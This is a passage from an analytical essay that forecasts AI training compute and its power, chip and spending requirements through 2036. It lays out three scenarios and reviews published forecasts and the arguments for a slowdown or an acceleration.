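Gains of 1.4x a year, the rate implied by the records for single sites, multiply to 28.9x over ten years. The table also shows 1.28x, Epoch AI's estimate of the average yearly gain in chips' energy efficiency from 2010 to 2024, and 1.5x as an optimistic case. Each row uses the same rate for watts and dollars.

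| Gain per year | Gain over ten years | Power for 100x | Cost of 100x | Power for 10,000x | Cost of 10,000x |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.28x | 12x | 8.5 GW | $300 billion | 850 GW | $30 trillion |
| 1.4x | 29x | 3.5 GW | $120 billion | 350 GW | $12 trillion |
| 1.5x | 58x | 1.7 GW | $61 billion | 170 GW | $6.1 trillion |

American power plants produced an average of 477 GW in 2023. The 10,000x machine would draw 73% of that if energy efficiency improves 1.4x a year, and 1.8 times the full 477 GW if it improves 1.28x a year. The machine would cost $12 trillion, a little over a third of annual American GDP, which Epoch's comparison of capex with GDP puts at about $33 trillion. Spread over five years, the cost would still be about 7% of GDP each year. The 100x machine would cost less than 0.4% of one year's GDP, which is less than Amazon alone plans to spend on capex in 2026.

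The starting price matters much less than the yearly gain. An early estimate for Amazon's New Carlisle site was $35 billion for 1.1 GW, or $32 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the two machines would cost $110 billion and $11 trillion. At Bernstein's figure of $47 billion per gigawatt, they would cost $164 billion and $16 trillion.

Using one rate of improvement for both compute per watt and compute per dollar also assumes that the price of a gigawatt stays constant, but it has been rising. If a gigawatt costs $80 billion to $100 billion in 2036, a level Nvidia's Jensen Huang expects it to reach before long, the 3.5 GW machine would cost $280 billion to $350 billion, and compute per dollar would have improved by only 1.26x to 1.29x a year.

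The multiples so far use a whole site as the baseline. A different baseline would change them greatly, because 100 days on that site would deliver 5.6e27 FLOP, already 280 times GPT-4's training compute. The next table compares four targets for a 100-day run in 2036, all assuming growth of 1.4x a year.

| Target | Training compute | Multiple of a run on today's site | Power in 2036 | Cost in 2036 |
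|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000x GPT-4 | 2e29 FLOP | 36x | 1.2 GW | $43 billion |
| 100x today's site | 5.6e29 FLOP | 100x | 3.5 GW | $120 billion |
| 10,000x Grok 4 | 5e30 FLOP | 890x | 31 GW | $1.1 trillion |
| 10,000x today's site | 5.6e31 FLOP | 10,000x | 350 GW | $12 trillion |

"10,000x by 2036" could therefore mean a site hardly bigger than Colossus 2 or one that needs its own national grid.

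These costs cover only the machine that does the training. If the largest run keeps using about 2.5% of the world's chips, the world will need 40 times as much hardware as the run uses. For 100x today's site, that means 140 GW and $4.8 trillion worldwide, even if every chip is new. For 10,000x, it means 14,000 GW, more than the 12,000 GW of generating capacity the head of the IEA expects the world to add over the decade.

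### How much more efficient chips can get

A 29-fold gain in ten years wouldn't come close to any fundamental limit. Colossus 2 uses about 4e-13 joules for each 8-bit operation, including the power for servers and networking, and a 29-fold improvement would lower this to about 1.5e-14. Landauer's limit, the thermodynamic minimum for ordinary computing, is about 3e-21 joules for each bit erased at room temperature. Even if one operation erases a thousand bits, the minimum is 3e-18 joules, and the chips of 2036 would still use about 5,000 times that.

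Engineering is more likely to slow the gains. Part of past progress came from the move from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers. Developers may be able to double the operations per watt again with 4-bit numbers, but they can't keep shortening the numbers. One such doubling spread over ten years adds about 7% a year, which would raise the historical rate from 1.28x a year to 1.37x. Using 1.4x instead of 1.28x therefore roughly assumes one more change of number format.

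Peak speed also may not reflect improvements that matter. In November 2026 Epoch AI reported that the world's capacity to run AI agents had grown 4.6x in a year, while its 8-bit computing power grew 2.6x. Newer chips move data faster, which lets them generate text faster. Since reinforcement learning consists largely of generating text, a developer could get more useful training out of a newer chip even if the FLOP count did not increase.

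Chip prices could fall even without technical improvements, because chip designers earn high profit margins. Deloitte's *Semiconductor industry outlook* notes that cheaper rival chips could push prices down across the market. But this gain would come only once, and Vladimir Nesov, discussing his 2025 forecast online, calculated that removing the margins entirely would cut the cost of a training system by 60% at most. That equals less than three years of normal progress at 1.4x a year.

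### Three scenarios for 2036

The scenarios below all start from the 33 million H100-equivalents sold in 2026, and from AI capex that rises from $1 trillion that year to $1.5 trillion in 2027. They differ after 2027. The growth factor for chip sales, measured in computing power, is the growth factor for spending multiplied by the growth factor for compute per dollar.

The projection for the 2036 run includes only chips that companies buy from 2030 through 2035, on the assumption that they have retired older chips. The largest run uses 2.5% of these chips for 90 days at 40% utilization. The power estimate is based on compute per watt improving 1.4x a year.

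| | Spending levels off | Spending follows revenue | AI speeds up its own supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth in spending after 2027 | none | 1.2x a year | 1.4x a year |
| Growth in compute per dollar | 1.3x a year | 1.3x a year | 1.4x a year |
| Growth in chip sales after 2027 | 1.3x a year | 1.56x a year | 1.96x a year |
| Spending in 2035 | $1.5 trillion | $6.5 trillion | $22 trillion |
| H100-equivalents in use in 2036 | 1.8 billion | 5.9 billion | 30 billion |
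| IT power they need | 150 GW | 420 GW | 1,850 GW |
| Largest run | 2.8e29 FLOP | 9.1e29 FLOP | 4.7e30 FLOP |
| Multiple of GPT-4 | 14,000x | 45,000x | 230,000x |
| Multiple of Grok 4 | 560x | 1,800x | 9,400x |
| Multiple of a 100-day run on today's largest site | 50x | 160x | 840x |
| What binds | Money | Power | Building power plants and chip factories |

**Spending levels off.** This scenario follows JPMorgan's forecast that AI capex will stop growing in 2028. The largest training run still passes 10,000 times GPT-4's compute, because the same $1.5 trillion buys more compute each year. Power is tight at first. The buildout needs almost 140 GW from 2027 through 2030, about 50% more than the IEA expects AI to add. After that, power is less of a constraint, since each year's chips need less power than the last, and companies can install them in buildings where they have retired older chips.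 Total power peaks at around 190 GW in the early 2030s. If compute per watt improves only 1.28x a year, the total instead reaches about 270 GW by the end of 2035.

Even if spending stays flat, AI would have to bring in about $3.6 trillion a year by 2036 to pay for the chips and buildings, on the previous section's middle assumptions. If it earned much less, spending would fall, and the training run would be smaller than the table shows.

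**Spending follows revenue.** If capex grows 20% a year, it will reach $6.5 trillion in 2035. To support that spending, customers would have to pay about $10 trillion a year for AI by 2036, a sixth of what the world's workers earn today. OpenAI and Anthropic together may now be earning about $136 billion a year. If theirs were the only AI revenue, it would have to grow a little over 50% a year for ten years, which is slower than they have grown recently but hard to maintain at that size.

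Power is the limit in this case. AI would need 420 GW, but the research firm BloombergNEF forecasts that all the world's data centers will use an average of only about 270 GW in 2035. Chips look less restrictive. If computing power per wafer rises 1.35x a year, the 2035 chips would need about 3.6 million leading-edge wafers, slightly fewer than the whole industry made in 2025. Factories would have ten years to expand while phones and computers kept their share.

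**AI speeds up its own supply.** Capex of $22 trillion a year isn't possible in today's economy, where it would be around a fifth of world output. It becomes conceivable if AI makes the economy grow about 10% a year, since capex would then be less than a tenth of output in 2035. The chips would need 1,850 GW, nearly half of all the electricity that BloombergNEF's forecast implies the world will use in 2035. Making them would take over six times as many leading-edge wafers as the industry made in 2025. This scenario therefore works only if AI also shortens the time it takes to build power plants, chip factories and the machines that equip them.

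In all three, the largest run grows about 1.6x, 1.8x and 2.1x a year, respectively, compared with 5x a year in the past. Each starts from 3.1e27 FLOP in 2026, for a run that uses 2.5% of the chips sold by the end of 2025.

None of the scenarios comes near a run 10,000 times as large as one on today's largest site. Even in the fastest, a developer would have to use 30% of the world's chips to reach that size. In the slower scenarios, using 8% of the world's chips, the high case for one run, would raise the largest run to 9e29 FLOP if spending levels off and 2.9e30 FLOP if it follows revenue. The largest run in the first scenario also depends on how fast compute per dollar improves. It is 1.6e29 FLOP at 1.2x a year and 4.8e29 FLOP at 1.4x.

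### Why multiplying the odds misleads

It is tempting to give power, chips and money each a probability and multiply them. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is a 70% chance of enough power for some large run, a 70% chance of enough chips, and a 70% chance of enough money. Multiplying gives

0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 34%

This is correct only if the three are independent, but demand for AI affects them all. When customers pay more for AI, investors lend more, utilities order more turbines, and memory makers build new production lines.

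To see the effect, suppose there is a 60% chance that demand stays strong. With strong demand, each condition has a 95% chance of being met, and with weak demand only 32.5%. Each one still has an overall chance of 70%. But the chance of meeting all three is

0.6 × 0.95³ + 0.4 × 0.325³ = 53%

The forecaster would have underestimated the odds by more than a third, even though each individual probability was right. The same mistake makes the failures look more varied than they are. In the example, nearly all successes happen when demand is strong, and most failures happen when demand is weak and several things fall short together.

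The link can also work in the opposite direction. When money is plentiful, developers bid for the same turbines, transformers and memory, which makes them harder to get. The shortages of packaging, memory and power equipment that the IEA reports have come during record spending. A forecaster who assumed that the three always improve together would then be too optimistic.

A better method is to describe one consistent future at a time, work out the largest training run each input would allow, and take the smallest of these. Epoch's 2024 report did something similar when it simulated power and chip supply together. The scenarios above are a much cruder version, without probabilities, because there is little evidence on how likely each one is.

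### Forecasts beyond 2030

Published forecasts for the 2030s mostly cover electricity and spending, but they can still show which scenario other analysts have in mind.

BloombergNEF expects the world's data centers to use 2,354 TWh in 2035, or 7% of world demand, according to ПРАЙМ's *Bloomberg* (2026), which is the source of the 270 GW average. It forecasts 194 GW for the United States, or 20% of the country's electricity, according to Hindustan Times' *AI boom could make data centers consume 20% of US electricity*. The 194 GW must be closer to peak demand than to an average, because an average that high would be 20% of US electricity only if the country's consumption roughly doubled. BloombergNEF found that the most data center capacity ever connected to the US grid in one year was 7.1 GW. At that pace, the country would be 19 GW short in 2035, even with on-site gas.

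Goldman Sachs projects about $7.6 trillion in AI capex from 2026 to 2031. Spending over the same years totals $8.5 trillion in the first scenario and $12 trillion in the second. Deloitte projects that worldwide sales of all chips will reach about $2 trillion a year in 2036, up from $975 billion in 2026. Sales at that level could cover the hardware in the first scenario but fall far short of the amount required in the second.

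The energy data company Enverus expects factories to make 25 GW of AI chips a year by 2030, with a range of 18 to 35 GW. The first scenario needs 31 GW that year, the second 53 GW and the third 113 GW. Even at the top of Enverus's range, 35 GW a year, supplying a 350 GW machine would take ten years of the world's production. Enverus's base case looks low, though, because the 33 million H100-equivalents sold in 2026 would already draw around 27 GW with their servers. The base case may count only the power of the chips.

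The scenario project Europe 2031, which builds on work by the group behind AI 2027, forecasts much faster growth. It projects that the world's AI data centers will grow from about 30 GW at the start of 2026 to 370 GW in 2031, with growth slowing from 2.2x a year to 1.25x as the supply of EUV lithography machines tightens. It estimates that about 700 of these machines will exist by 2031, and that half of their capacity could produce chips for 390 to 430 GW between 2026 and 2031. The third scenario needs chips for about 480 GW over the same years, which would take somewhat more than half of the machines' total capacity. More than half of those chips would be needed in 2030 and 2031. If Europe 2031's final growth rate of 1.25x a year continued for five more years, AI would use about 1,100 GW in 2036, between the second and third scenarios.

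The market forecasts therefore fit the first scenario best. That is some evidence for it, but weaker than their agreement suggests, because forecasters have repeatedly raised their numbers. For example, BloombergNEF's forecast of 194 GW was 83% higher than its estimate from the previous December.

### The case for a slowdown

Nesov (2025), in *Slowdown After 2028*, made the best-known argument that growth in training compute will drop sharply. He compared the machines that leading developers use for training:

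1. From 2022 to 2026, their computing power grows about 3.55x a year.
2. Performance per dollar improves only about 1.4x a year, so most of the growth comes from larger budgets.
3. At that pace a training system costs $140 billion in 2028, which he considered "borderline plausible", and $770 billion in 2030, which he thought probably couldn't happen unless AI became far more capable.
4. Once budgets stop growing, only the 1.4x remains.

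In his projection, training compute would grow about 2,000-fold from 2022 to 2028, to around 5e28 FLOP. The next 2,000-fold increase would take another 22 years, until about 2050, which is growth of about 1.4x a year. Eight years of growth at that rate after 2028 gives 7e29 FLOP in 2036, between the first two scenarios.

One respondent to Nesov argued that 1.4x is too low, because factories will keep making more chips even if investment slows, and suggested 1.3x a year from production and 1.2x from better hardware, or 1.56x together. This happens to equal the growth in chip sales in the second scenario, and would give 1.8e30 FLOP in 2036. Nesov later accepted a rate close to that, with budgets growing 1.1x a year, and moved his date from 2050 to about 2045. He still expected investment to fall painfully in the early 2030s before growth resumed.

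His argument depends on the claim in the third step, which recent evidence has weakened somewhat. He made the forecast conditional on AI not becoming a transformative commercial success by about 2029. Since then, Anthropic's revenue has grown 14-fold in a year, and by one count its compute commitments total roughly $800 billion. But those commitments run for years and cover much more than one training system. The largest site due in 2028 will also have less than a third of the computing power he projected for that year's training systems, so the slowdown for single sites could come early.

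Nesov also expected a shortage of text. Many recent models activate only a small part of their parameters for each token, which saves compute but requires more training data. At 240 tokens per active parameter, his estimate for very sparse models, a run of 5e28 FLOP needs 1,400 trillion tokens. Common Crawl, a large public archive of the web, holds about 240 trillion before filtering. Developers can repeat text about five times with little loss, but 15 repetitions are much less useful. The run in the first scenario would need about 3,300 trillion tokens. The shortage is a serious problem for pretraining on human writing, but matters less for reinforcement learning, in which the model generates most of the text itself. In 2025, Nesov doubted that reinforcement learning would create new abilities rather than bring out ones the model already had.

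The philosopher Toby Ord is more concerned with what developers get for their compute. On the 80,000 Hours podcast he said that every halving of a model's remaining error takes about a million times as much compute. That corresponds to

error ∝ compute^(−0.05)

By this formula, 100 times the compute lowers the remaining error by 21%, and 10,000 times the compute lowers it by 37%. Ord also found that reinforcement learning scales much worse than pretraining, and that the cost of running AI agents may be growing faster than the length of the tasks they can do. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, he predicted "appreciable slowing in 2027+".

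If he is right, companies will eventually find that another tenfold increase isn't worth the price, and spending will level off even though lenders are still willing to fund it. His argument is weakest where it infers usefulness from error, because a model with slightly lower error can be much better at a particular task. On two tests of science and mathematics, Epoch AI found that scores rose by 14 and 19 percentage points for each tenfold increase in training compute. Customers pay for completed tasks, so revenue is a better guide than the error rate to whether spending will continue.

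A reply in *Thoughts on Toby Ord's AI Scaling Series* raises a different objection, that even if AI's share of the economy stops growing, effective compute would still rise tenfold every 1.6 years if algorithms improve 3x a year and hardware 1.4x. Ord concluded that rising compute will soon help substantially less unless someone finds a new way to scale. Both positions allow growth in physical compute to slow to roughly the rate in the first scenario.

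Past predictions of a slowdown have come too early. Forecasters can be right about why growth must end and still be years off on the date. Before the current buildout, CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, argued that researchers would have to rely less on adding compute and more on efficient or specialized methods. Developers then increased their spending many times over.

### The case for acceleration

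Those who expect faster growth usually think AI will ease the limits on its own supply. For example, if AI can do a large part of the world's work, its owners can spend trillions of dollars a year on chips and still make a profit. GATE, an economic model that follows this logic, implies that $25 trillion should be invested in AI immediately. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* calls that result dubious, because investors want to see returns before they commit such sums.

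AI systems could also speed up the buildout by designing better chips, planning projects and eventually directing robots that build power plants and factories. Epoch AI says automation could shorten lead times but calls the idea very speculative. So far, neither the building times of gigawatt sites nor the wait for gas turbines shows any sign of it. The third scenario requires those times to start falling by about 2030, because the chips in use in 2036 will need factories and power plants that open in the years before.

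Progress could also speed up without more chips if AI systems take over the research that improves AI algorithms. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), which Forethought presents as a rough note, concludes that there is a good chance a fixed supply of chips wouldn't prevent this acceleration, even though researchers need compute to test their ideas. Such an acceleration could produce much more capable models while the training compute in the scenarios hardly changed. It would raise physical compute only later, once the better models earned enough to pay for more chips or helped to build them.
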